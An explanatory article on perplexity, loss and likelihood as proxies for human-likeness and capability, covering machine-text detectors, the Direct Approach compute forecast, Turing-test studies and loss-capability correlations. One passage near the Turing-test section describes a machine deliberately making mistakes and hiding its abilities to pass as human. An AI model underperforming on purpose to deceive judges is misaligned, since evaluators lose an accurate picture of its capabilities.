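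Tan and colleagues checked this on a tuned version of Meta's Llama 2 7B. They generated 50,000 answers with 25 sampling settings and resampled them into many collections. Across collections, the average log-probability under the original model and the average reward had a correlation of −0.93. Across individual answers, the rank correlation was +0.38. The more probable of two answers tended to earn a higher reward, but the settings that produced more probable answers overall earned less reward. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

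This is a problem for benchmarks, which are meant to rank systems. A score based on probability under a model of human text could rank individual answers roughly correctly and still put the systems in the wrong order. The experiment covers only one family of models and only English text, and it measures quality by the reward, which is only a proxy for what people prefer.

### Carrots and socks

Many researchers still use perplexity to check that a model's output is fluent. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez et al., 2026) tested this practice on small models from 2025 (0.6 to 14 billion parameters). The team made the models write about given concepts by prompting them, training them further or altering their internal activations. A separate model computed the perplexity of the results, and a larger one graded their fluency from 0 to 2. On a sample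 of about 1,200 texts, the grader's fluency score matched a human rater's about 85% of the time.

Over 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was zero. Perplexity was low both for fluent text and for a model stuck repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". It was high both for some broken text and for a graceful sentence about the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer. A much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, correlated with fluency at 0.81. That measure works because the typical failure in these experiments was repetition, but it would also give a perfect score to a random list of words from a dictionary. Macocco and colleagues think perplexity may still be suitable for comparing models, but they found it unreliable for judging individual texts.

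A model can also have low perplexity while making a plain mistake. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the task of copying strings of 0s and 1s. If a model of a common type copies some endless string with near-certainty at any length, then there are other strings that it copies wrongly while its perplexity stays close to the minimum. The paper's test case was a long row of 0s with a single 1 at the end. A model that is good at copying 0s writes another 0 in place of the 1. Perplexity is based on the average error across all tokens, so the longer the string, the less this one mistake raises it.

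### Detectors that look for probable text

Detectors of machine-written text often use the same quantity as proxy (b). The simplest detector computes a text's average log-likelihood under a reference model and flags the text if the value is high. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for Chinese text, explains that this method assumes machine text tends to follow a language model's learned probabilities more closely than human text does. So the detector would flag a text that proxy (b) would rate as exceptionally human.

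The assumption that less probable text is more human depends on how the model chooses its tokens. It works for beam search, whose output is more probable than human text. But GPT-2's unrestricted samples were less probable than human text, so they would count as more human than people's own writing, even though they were closer to gibberish.

More elaborate detectors use likelihood less directly. DetectGPT makes small changes to a text and checks how the log-likelihood responds. The idea, according to *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025), is that machine text tends to sit near a local peak in likelihood, so altered versions are less probable. The same paper notes that such methods depend on the reference model and text length, and that paraphrasing can make several kinds of detector much less effective. Detectors are also weaker on unfamiliar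 subjects such as medicine or law, where both human and machine text may be improbable under the reference model. *DivScore* (2025) describes how the gap between them then collapses.

Some recent detectors compare perplexities instead of relying on a single raw value. *Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) shuffles a text and measures how much its perplexity changes, and reports far fewer false alarms than earlier detectors. Binoculars, which *DivScore* discusses, compares the perplexities of two closely related language models on the same text. This can correct for the subject, since an unusual topic makes the text less probable under both models.

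### Would a likelihood judge always fail the human?

Distinguishing a raw likelihood from a comparison also settles a dispute about using likelihood in an imitation game. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) describes a judge who reads a stream of tokens and decides whether a person or a machine is producing it. One reader objected that a language model should win this game every time, because it can always write the token that a human would most probably have written, whereas each real person has a personality and a recognisable way of writing that differ from the average. The reader concluded that a judge who asks how likely a human was to produce each token would fail the human in almost every run.

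The objection is correct if the judge uses raw likelihood. Suppose the 90% coin stands for the human and a machine that always prints "heads" stands for the language model. The judge declares the more probable sequence to be the human one, so the coin loses unless it lands heads all 100 times. A machine that prints heads 95% of the time also wins almost nine out of ten games, because it produces fewer tails than the coin.

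But Liu's judge uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the text if a human is writing divided by its probability if the machine is. Against the machine that only prints heads, a single tail proves that the sequence is human, since the machine never prints one. After 100 heads, the ratio is about 38,000 to 1 in favour of the machine. Against the 95% machine, every tail doubles the odds on the human (0.10 / 0.05) and every head lowers them by about 5% (0.90 / 0.95). A typical human sequence with ten tails ends at about 8 to 1 for the human, and a typical machine sequence with five tails at about 5 to 1 for the machine. Text that is too probable is therefore evidence that the machine wrote it. The judge will sometimes be wrong, but the logarithm of the ratio, averaged over human text, is the KL divergence, which is never negative.

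The penalty for an unusual personal style is also limited. Suppose the judge's human hypothesis is that any one of eight billion people may be writing, all equally likely. The probability of a text under this hypothesis is the average over all of them, so it is at least one eight-billionth of the probability under the actual author's own habits. An unusual style can therefore lower the text's log-probability by at most 33 bits, compared with a judge who knew those habits from the start. This limit holds for a text of any length because the judge, in effect, learns the author's habits while reading.

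This all assumes that the judge knows the right probabilities for people. A judge who wrongly believes that the human coin lands heads 99% of the time would give odds of about 240,000 to 1 that a typical human sequence with ten tails came from the machine. Liu acknowledges that real judges don't know these probabilities exactly, since nobody can say precisely how much more likely a given person is than GPT-3 to begin with the words "Forty cats".

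## Can a machine be required to write indistinguishably from a human?

Under proxy (c), a machine passes only if a judge can't tell its writing from a person's. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, a report for the research institute Epoch, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) based a forecast on this criterion. They estimated the computation needed to train a language model whose text a skilled judge could not distinguish from human text over a stated length, such as that of a scientific paper. Barnett named the method the Direct Approach.

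### How many tokens give a machine away

Suppose the judge starts with even odds that a person wrote the text and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each new token, which adds the log of that ratio to the log odds. If a person is writing, the average amount added per token is the KL divergence, which is the model's excess loss. The excess loss therefore measures how fast a perfect judge can tell the model from a person.

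The judge also needs a rule for stopping. Barnett and Besiroglu use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald described in 1945. The judge sets two thresholds, for example odds of 10 to 1 for the human and 10 to 1 for the machine, and reads until the odds cross one of them. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, so

tokens needed ≈ 2.30 / (loss − entropy)

With the 90% coin as the human and the 95% coin as the machine, each toss of the human coin yields 0.021 nats of evidence on average. Odds of 10 to 1 correspond to 2.30 nats, so the test would take about 110 tosses if the judge always reached the correct threshold. But the odds fluctuate and sometimes cross the wrong threshold first. A judge who stops at 10 to 1 is wrong about once in eleven times, so the average evidence at the end is (10/11 − 1/11) of 2.30 nats, or 1.88. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for this,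 which reduces the estimated average length of the test by nearly a fifth.

A model's k-performance is the number of samples a judge needs to tell its output from a human's. If a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, almost no single game is long enough to identify the program, and it probably plays about as well as a grandmaster or better.

Words, unlike coin tosses, are not independent, so Barnett and Besiroglu treat language as stationary and ergodic. Roughly, this means that the statistics of the text don't change over time and that averages over one very long text match averages over everything its source could produce. The average evidence per token then approaches the excess loss as the text gets longer, as it does with coins.

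The derivation has another gap, because the excess loss gives the evidence per token only when a person is writing. When the machine is writing, the average is the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which the loss doesn't measure. The two values are close for the two coins (0.021 and 0.017 nats), but for the program that always writes *blue*, the value is infinite when a person is writing and only 1 bit per word when the program is. Liu, whose essay explains the method, assumes that the two directions are roughly equal once a model is good enough.

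### Slow judges

No human judge knows all these probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu describe a real judge as a perfect one who learns more slowly. In their model, the judge divides the logarithm of each piece of evidence by a constant, the slowdown, so a slowdown of 10 makes the test ten times as long. A judge who noticed only one clue in ten would take just as long on average.

Nobody had measured the slowdown, so Barnett and Besiroglu averaged guesses from Epoch's staff. The 15th percentile was about 10 and the 85th about 289. They also proposed an experiment in which volunteers uncover a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure who or what wrote it. The slowdown is the number of words the volunteers read divided by the number a perfect judge would need.

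Liu roughly estimated the slowdown using data from *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023), an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Liu assumed that a player saw 30 to 50 tokens from the partner and guessed right 60% to 70% of the time. These assumptions give 0.01 to 0.03 nats per token, compared with an estimated 0.14 for a perfect judge of GPT-4, so the slowdown would be between 5 and 14. However, the game used several models, and Liu could estimate training compute only for GPT-4.

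### From training compute to excess loss

The last step connects the excess loss to the cost of training. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the results of over 400 training runs. It is usually called the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they trained with its help:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues say it should correspond to the entropy of natural text.

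Training takes about C = 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. With a fixed C, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows how to find the best compromise: replace D with C/6N and set the derivative of the loss with respect to N to zero. The loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. Both terms then shrink in proportion to C raised to the power −αβ/(α+β). With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this gives

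excess loss = 1070 / C^0.154 nats per token

A model can go undetected for twice as long only if its excess loss halves, which takes about 90 times the compute because the exponent is so small.

### Liu's example: GPT-4 and a 4,000-word paper

Liu suggests treating peer review as a Turing test and saying AGI has arrived when an AI scientist's papers pass. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but a common estimate is 2×10^25 FLOP. From that estimate, the formula gives an excess loss of about 0.14 nats per token. With a slowdown of 10 and a threshold of 10 to 1, the judge needs 10 × 2.30 / 0.136, or about 170 tokens, which Liu rounds to 150 words.

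A scientific paper of 4,000 words is about 27 times as long. The excess loss would have to fall by the same factor, which would take 27^(1/0.154), or about two billion, times GPT-4's compute. That is about 4×10^34 FLOP. Assuming that GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, Liu estimates that training would cost $2×10^16, or 200 years of world GDP. Liu concludes that the first AGI will almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT.

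The result depends heavily on the slowdown and on the scaling law. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart. The published formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponents too coarsely, and their fitting program had stopped too early and produced error margins so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The new fit has α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which raises the exponent on compute from 0.154 to 0.178. GPT-4's estimated excess loss falls to 0.084 nats, and it now goes undetected for about 275 tokens.

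The table shows the compute needed for Liu's paper, about 4,600 tokens long, as a multiple of GPT-4's. The threshold is 10 to 1 throughout.

| Slowdown | Original Chinchilla law | Re-fitted law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect judge) | 6×10^15 | 3×10^12 |
| 10 | 2×10^9 | 7×10^6 |
| 50 | 59,000 | 860 |
| 250 | 1.7 | 0.1 |

With a slowdown of 10, the new fit cuts Liu's cost estimate from 200 years of world GDP to about nine months. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) has a fit for a different collection of web text that gives almost the same answer, about nine million times GPT-4's compute. The slowdown matters even more than the choice of fit. Across the slowdowns that Epoch's staff thought plausible, the original law's answer ranges from two billion times GPT-4's compute to less than GPT-4 had already used.

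Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tested Epoch's forecasting tool in a similar way. The tool predicts when AI will become transformative, meaning it changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The median date was originally 2033, but it moved to 2076 when Convergence Analysis assumed good judges, with slowdowns mostly between 2 and 5. Requiring ten times as much indistinguishable text moved the date to 2057. In a separate version of the model, replacing the original Chinchilla law with the new fit lowered the median compute from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP.

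All these figures also extrapolate the law far beyond the data. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for formulas that fitted each at least as well as the one the standard procedure returns. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, these formulas gave estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Poor optimisation caused some of the spread, but in a synthetic example two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise found that the Chinchilla formula's predictions got worse the further they were extrapolated in compute. Even measured from GPT-4, Liu's calculation extrapolates compute by a factor of two billion.

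### An upper bound read as a requirement

Even with perfect inputs, the calculation wouldn't show how much compute AGI needs. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that indistinguishability implies competence, since a good enough judge could identify a machine's papers if their arguments were worse than those in human papers. But they point out that the reverse is false, because a program can play Go very well and still be easy to tell from a person. The compute needed for indistinguishable text is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed for equally good text, at least for models trained in this way.

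A small difference in style shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose a machine writes papers as good as any scientist's but uses semicolons for 2% of its tokens, while people use them for 1%. A perfect judge who looks only at semicolons reaches odds of 10 to 1 that the writer is a machine after about 600 tokens of its text. Given a full paper, the judge identifies the machine almost every time, although nothing is wrong with its science. More training would eventually remove the habit, and Liu's two billion covers removing every such habit until their combined effect is too small to notice.

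In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere describes the result as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on scaling laws continuing and the simplifying assumptions doing little harm. Sempere liked the approach but thought Epoch should state this limitation more prominently. Liu's conclusion shows why, since Liu treats compute that would be sufficient for AGI as necessary. This makes the definition an unreachable target, because a system could do everything a scientist does and still fail to meet it.

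Barnett was more cautious. In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, a post that introduced the report, he gave 10^40 FLOP as a reasonable hard upper bound for training transformative AI with 2022 algorithms, and 10^30 to 10^35 as his central estimate. To reach these figures, he suggested choosing the slowdown based on the length of text over which the Chinchilla model could reason coherently. If it could manage a tweet but not a short blog post, the slowdown would be at least 10 but less than 50. This is a sensible way to get a rough number, but it replaces a measurement of judges with an impression of the model's capability, which the method was supposed to measure.

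Real peer review also differs from the test in the calculation because reviewers judge whether a paper is good, and may accept one that is obviously machine-written. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment in which the team, with the organisers' permission, submitted three papers written entirely by an AI system to a workshop at a machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI but not which ones. One paper scored above the average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as agreed. The other two fell short, and the team thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference. One success at a workshop is weak evidence of scientific ability, but it shows that a machine can get a paper past reviewers with far less than 4×10^34 FLOP, since no developer had trained a model with even a millionth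 of that.

### The entropy term and the novelty of papers

The method works only if the entropy is known precisely. For a 4,600-token paper and a slowdown of 10, the excess loss must be below 0.005 nats per token. But the original fit put the entropy, E, at 1.69 nats, and the re-fit put it at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. That standard error alone is six times the allowed excess loss, so nobody could tell from a model's loss whether it had passed.

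A commenter on Barnett's post argued that E is only the loss that one architecture, trained in one way, would approach on one collection of text, and need not be the entropy of anything. Barnett agreed, but replied that E should correspond to the entropy if the range of possible models is large enough. He also accepted that the Chinchilla models probably would not reach that entropy, partly because they can use only a limited amount of preceding text.

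If E is above the true entropy by, say, 0.05 nats per token, the KL divergence can never fall below 0.05, and a judge with a slowdown of 10 needs at most about 460 tokens, however much compute the developer spends. A paper-length target would then be unreachable for that kind of model, and the formula would not show this.

The same commenter asked why a loss near E should indicate human-level reasoning when people predict tokens worse than GPT models do. Barnett answered that the method depends on how well people can recognise text and has almost nothing to do with how well they predict it. In 2021 he had looked for a human-level perplexity, but he gave up because he had effectively identified human level with E, which under the scaling law takes infinite compute to reach.

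Another objection was that an important paper goes beyond all earlier ones, so a model that imitates the existing literature perfectly might only rehash it. Barnett called this a good point. He said he was trying to measure how hard it is to train a model that thinks reliably over long texts, and he cited GPT-3.5's poetry as evidence that models can produce new work. Poems are a weak comparison, though, because nobody has to check a new poem against an experiment. Another commenter said that most science requires looking at the world. Barnett agreed, and called it questionable to assume that good machine reasoners would soon transform the economy.

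Sempere wondered whether texts with new discoveries fit the assumption of ergodicity, and objected more strongly to the assumption of a constant slowdown. Judges who knew they were slow could correct for it. Sempere thought real judges were more likely to make mistakes, sometimes taking evidence for the machine as evidence for the human. Clues also don't always arrive at a steady rate. A model might write thousands of ordinary tokens and then make one glaring error that reveals it as a machine, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures.

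### Training against every judge of a given kind

Training a model to maximize the likelihood of human text already makes it harder to detect, so developers don't need to hire judges for this. In *Are GANs overkill for NLP?*, Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai explain why with a model that chooses each word independently. If a judge notices that *the* is too rare in the machine's text, raising its probability makes the machine harder to detect and also raises the likelihood of human text. They prove that for a broad class of models, minimizing detectability and maximizing likelihood have the same optimum, provided the models can represent whatever the judges can notice.

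Without that condition, maximizing likelihood and producing convincing samples can conflict. Suppose a model can only describe people's ages as spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The likelihood is highest when the maximum is the age of the oldest living person, which was 119 when the paper was written. But then about 17% of the model's people are over 100, which any judge would find odd. A lower maximum would produce more convincing samples, but the loss would be infinite because the model would give the oldest person a probability of zero.

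*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) extends the connection to longer passages. The judge is a program of limited size that reads k consecutive tokens and the text before them, then answers yes or no. Its advantage is the difference between how often it answers yes for machine text and for real text. Cao and Vempala prove that if some judge has an advantage of a, then adjusting the model to avoid what the judge flags lowers its loss by at least a²/4k nats per token. So if a slightly larger model can't lower the loss by that much, no judge of that size has an advantage that large. The developer doesn't need to know what any of the judges test for.

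The theorem concerns recurrent neural networks, an older design than current language models use, and it assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a given size. The network's size grows only moderately with k, but the running time in the guarantee grows at least exponentially. Cao and Vempala give an example of why a practical model may fall short. A program can easily write a large number followed by its prime factors by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A language model has to write the number first and then factor it, which is much harder, but a judge can catch a mistake just by multiplying the factors.

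They also give a bound for judges of unlimited power:

advantage ≤ √(k × excess loss / 2)

Suppose we want to guarantee that no judge can tell whether a person or a model wrote a 4,600-token passage more than 55% of the time, when people wrote half the passages. This corresponds to an advantage of 0.1, so the bound requires an excess loss below about 0.000004 nats per token. That is roughly a thousand times lower than the value for a judge with a slowdown of 10, and reaching it would take about 10^49 FLOP under the re-fitted law. Like the Direct Approach, the bound gives a sufficient condition, so a model might fool every judge with less compute.

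Limiting the judge can also bring the test closer to the capability. Cao and Vempala point out that checks for correctness or logical coherence can serve as judges. A judge that checks only whether a proof is valid would ignore semicolons. But strict indistinguishability is still the wrong standard. If 5% of human proofs contained errors and none of the machine's did, the judge could tell them apart because the machine was better.

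### Five minutes with a human judge

With human judges and short chats, the same criterion has the opposite problem of being too easy to meet. In the 1950 paper that introduced the Turing test, Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. In the two-minute chats of *Human or Not?*, more than 1.5 million players guessed right 68% of the time overall. They judged real people to be human in 73% of chats and bots to be human in 40%, so they could still tell the two apart to some extent.

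*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used a stricter design. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was human. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from an online recruitment site. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the judge they were human. Others also received a persona prompt, which told them to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The study also included ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's own words into questions.

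| System | Persona prompt | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | no | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% |
| ELIZA | no | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% |

If judges could not tell the machine from the human, they would pick each as the human about 50% of the time. They picked GPT-4.5 with a persona 73% of the time, so it was distinguishable from people, and reversing every verdict would have identified the machine at that same rate. The judges could perceive a difference but were wrong about which side was human. A constant slowdown can't explain this, because a slow judge who reads the evidence correctly is still right more often than wrong. Sempere's judge, who sometimes counts evidence toward the wrong side, fits the result better.

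A score above 50% also shows that the test no longer measures what its name suggests. A machine can match a judge's idea of a human more closely than a real stranger does, even though it can't be more human than the stranger. Once a system does this, a higher score reflects the judges' expectations more than the system itself. The lowest scores show a similar problem, with ELIZA slightly above GPT-4o. GPT-4o can write programs and translate between languages, whereas ELIZA applies a short list of rules. The two-point difference may be chance, but any useful measure of capability would put GPT-4o far above ELIZA.

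The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score without giving it any new knowledge or skill, so the score is hard to read as a measure of general capability. The test measures the ability to play a particular kind of person in a short chat, which GPT-4.5 clearly had. But it is trivially easy as a test of whether a machine can do a scientist's work, because five minutes of small talk rarely require that kind of work.

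Which systems pass also depends on the threshold. If judges can be right up to 70% of the time, the figure Turing used, GPT-4.5 passes even without a persona, since judges identified it correctly only 64% of the time. ELIZA misses by seven percentage points. If the threshold is 50%, only the two models with personas pass.

The test can be harder for a more capable system to pass unless the system hides what it can do. In Turing's sample dialogue, the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the reply comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. Turing explained that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise expose it. The same applies to a system that can answer at once in forty languages or find the flaw in a long proof. Each new skill gives the judge another way to recognise the system, so it has to appear slower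 and more ignorant than it is. A developer who trained only for this test would have a reason to suppress the abilities that make the system useful.

### Naming the judge and the length

Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, argue that any claim about a model's capability should specify who is evaluating it. They compare this with a coin toss, which is fair when the person calling it judges by eye but is no longer random for someone with sensors and a computer fast enough to predict how it will land. They also recommend that developers who spend more on models spend more on evaluators too, since a judge good enough for last year's model may be too weak for the next one.

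A claim of indistinguishability also has to specify the length of the text. By Liu's formula, a perfect judge would recognise GPT-4 after about 17 tokens, or one sentence. For the same model, a judge with a slowdown of 10 would need 170 tokens, and one with a slowdown of 250 would need about 4,200, almost a whole scientific paper. With a perfect judge and a long paper, even a machine that is an excellent scientist would probably fail, while a casual judge with five minutes of chat will pass a system that can do little more than chat. Some combination of judge and length in between may pass only systems that have the capability. Finding it would require another way of measuring the capability, which the indistinguishability test was supposed to make unnecessary.

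## When does better prediction of text mean more capability?

The loss can be useful without any human threshold. A developer can compare two models by computing the loss of each on the same text and preferring the model with the lower loss. This is easy because it requires only text, with no questions to write or answers to mark. The comparison assumes that a model that predicts text better is also better at what people want it to do.

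### What an average can hide

The loss is an average over tokens, and most tokens have little to do with whether an answer is right. Suppose that in a text of 10,000 tokens, one gives the result of a long calculation. A good model assigns this token a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.01 nats. A worse model assigns it 0.01, for a loss of 4.61 nats. If the two agree on every other token, the worse model's average loss is higher by 4.60 / 10,000, or 0.00046 nats per token. This small difference separates a model that almost always gets the result right from one that almost never does. By the original Chinchilla scaling law, GPT-4's loss would have been higher by the same amount if OpenAI had used about 2% less training compute.

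Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, describe a more extreme case. They were writing about images, but the argument also works for text. Before each document, a model picks a number from 1 to 100. If the number is 1, it writes with a good model p, and otherwise it produces random noise q. The probability of a document x is then

0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x) ≥ 0.01 p(x)

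Suppose a model writes gibberish 99 times out of 100 and otherwise samples from a good model. Its loss on a whole document exceeds the good model's by at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, which is 0.0046 nats per token for a document of 1,000 tokens. If the model recited memorised articles instead of writing gibberish, nearly all its documents would look perfect, but its loss would still be within 4.6 nats of the good model's.

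The noisy model could still be very useful, as Theis and colleagues point out, because a prompt changes the odds of getting noise. Suppose the noise consists of tokens drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 50,000, which gives real text a loss of 10.8 nats per token, and the good model's loss is 3. Each token of a real question then shifts the odds towards the good model by 7.8 nats, and the noise started only 4.6 nats ahead. After two tokens, the odds are about 60,000 to 1 that the model will continue sensibly, so a user who always starts with a question would almost never see the noise.

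Both examples are artificial. They prove that a model with a good loss can still have a serious weakness, but only experiments can show whether this happens in models that developers actually train.

### Compressing text and answering questions

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the loss of 31 public models with their scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. A program can use a model's probabilities to compress a text to about as many bits as the model's total loss on it, so a lower loss means a smaller file. To avoid text the models had already seen, the team measured loss on recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, about 100 million characters of each.

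The models split text into tokens in different ways, so their losses per token were not comparable. The team therefore used bits per character, which *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) writes as a product:

bits per character = loss per token × tokens per character

A model can have a lower loss per token than another and still be the worse predictor if its tokens are shorter. For example, a model with a loss of 4 bits per token and an average of four characters per token has a loss of 1 bit per character. A model with a loss of 3 bits per token but an average of only 2.5 characters per token has a higher loss per character, 1.2 bits.

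Average benchmark scores were almost a straight-line function of bits per character. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect line, and the typical error was 3.1 percentage points. Rewording a prompt can change a score by that much. But the models' scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 8 points (calculated from the correlation and typical error). Among models only a third as spread out, errors of the same size would weaken the correlation to about −0.64. Bits per character is therefore good for separating weak models from strong ones, but much less informative about two close competitors.

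The correlation also depended on the choice of text. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues used web pages to predict mathematics scores, or code to predict general knowledge. For MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, it strengthened from −0.89 to −0.93 when they replaced web pages with textbooks.

Huang and colleagues excluded Alibaba's Qwen models from the mathematics comparison. Those models predicted some benchmark questions suspiciously well, so the questions had probably been in their training data. That gave the team a reason for the exclusion independent of the fit, which always improves when points off the line are left out. Loss also has the advantage that it is hard to train a model for text that nobody has written yet, so a model that scores far above the line may do so because it was optimised for the benchmark. DeepSeek's coding models were also above the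 line on two programming benchmarks, and the team could only guess why.

### Equal loss on equal data

Public models differ in many ways at once, which complicates comparisons between them. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) removed most of these differences in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by training over 30 models on the same English and Chinese text, with the same tokeniser and design. The models had between 300 million and 32 billion parameters. Large and small models that reached the same loss scored about the same on 12 tasks. The correlation between loss and score was −0.99 for trivia questions and for choosing the likely next event in a story.

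Exam questions and mathematics problems behaved differently. On MMLU, where each question has four options, every model scored about 25% until its loss fell to roughly 2.2, and then scores began to climb. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until that point, so all-or-nothing marking did not cause the plateau. The loss still ranks the models correctly, but over part of its range a lower loss brings no gain in this capability. A developer who watched the loss fall from 2.6 to 2.3, for example, would have seen no progress on MMLU. Du and colleagues warn that the value of 2.2 applies only to this training text and tokeniser.

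Of these similarities, pretraining data seems to matter most. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) varied how models were trained and, for more than 6,000 saved states of models, plotted the loss on ordinary text against the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Changing the pretraining data, the text used in the first and longest stage of training, moved the curve a great deal. Even removing duplicates from one collection shifted it slightly. Model size and training settings had almost no effect, and neither did replacing the transformer, the usual design for language models, with a very different one called Mamba. The tokeniser generally had only a minor effect, but the team measured loss per byte of text, which already corrects for the length of tokens.

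However, a model's loss on correct answers can fall without its test score rising. If a model raises the probability of the correct option from 0.01 to 0.1 and that of a wrong option from 0.02 to 0.2, its loss on the correct answer falls by 2.3 nats, but it still picks the wrong one. In practice, one Mamba model never did better than chance on a set of difficult science questions, even though its losses followed the curve as closely as on other tasks.

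Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call the general pattern the "perplexity-capability correspondence": with the pretraining data held fixed, models of the same perplexity have the same capabilities. They credit it to Mayilvahanan and colleagues and assume it in their own work, which uses small models to learn how to build larger ones. The assumption is reasonable there because they change the model and keep the data the same. But the claim about capabilities goes beyond what Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested, since they compared losses with other losses. The experiment by Du and colleagues supports the claim better because they measured actual scores, though they tested few differences in design.

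In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) expect the gap in loss between the richest developers and everyone else to shrink, and the gap in capability with it, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. They support the link between loss and capability by fitting an S-shaped curve to MMLU scores. But they calculated the losses from each model's size and amount of training data, using the Chinchilla formula, so the curve shows that scores rise with scale and doesn't test whether measured loss predicts them. A small gap in average loss can also hide a large gap on particular tasks, as the example with 10,000 tokens showed. Gundlach and colleagues find that the richest developers keep their lead for longer on tasks with several steps. For instance, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps in 37% of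 attempts, while a model that gets each step right 98% of the time does so in 13%.

### Tasks that scale irregularly

Developers want to predict large models' scores from tests of small ones. This is easiest if a task's score falls on a straight line when plotted against some simple transformation of the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamines another team's published results for 46 tasks and finds such a line for only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, scattered too widely or had no trend.

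The loss is still informative for some of the 61% of tasks. A sudden jump in scores, as on MMLU, is hard to forecast, but better prediction still brings more capability. Some of the irregularity also comes from the experiments. A benchmark of yes-or-no questions had no visible trend in one set of models because their losses were too similar, but had a clearer trend in another set with a wider range of losses. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one team's experiments but improved smoothly in another team's, which offered more answer choices.

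Another result in the same paper is more worrying for anyone who uses loss to choose training data. The researchers compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, on answering questions in a conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to give better answers at a given loss when loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models did when it was measured on program code. The models and their answers were the same in both cases. This is probably because RedPajama contains more code, so a model trained on C4 has a high loss on code however well it handles a conversation.

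### Confident mistakes

The loss depends on how confident a model is as well as on whether it is right. Veličković and colleagues separate the two in a simple case in which a model answers yes-or-no questions, always with the same confidence c, and is right a share a of the time. Its loss is

−a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

Here are four invented models.

| Accuracy | Confidence | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
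| 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.500 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.692 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 |

The third model is right nine times out of ten, but its loss is almost the same as that of a coin toss because each mistake adds so much to it. Anyone choosing by loss would prefer the second model, which makes twice as many mistakes. The last two models could give the same answers to every question. The penalty for overconfidence makes sense for a weather forecast, but if users see only the answer, it makes the loss a poor guide to which model is more often right. When Veličković and colleagues tracked models learning to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, they found that choosing by loss led to the wrong model mainly when the test strings differed from the training strings.

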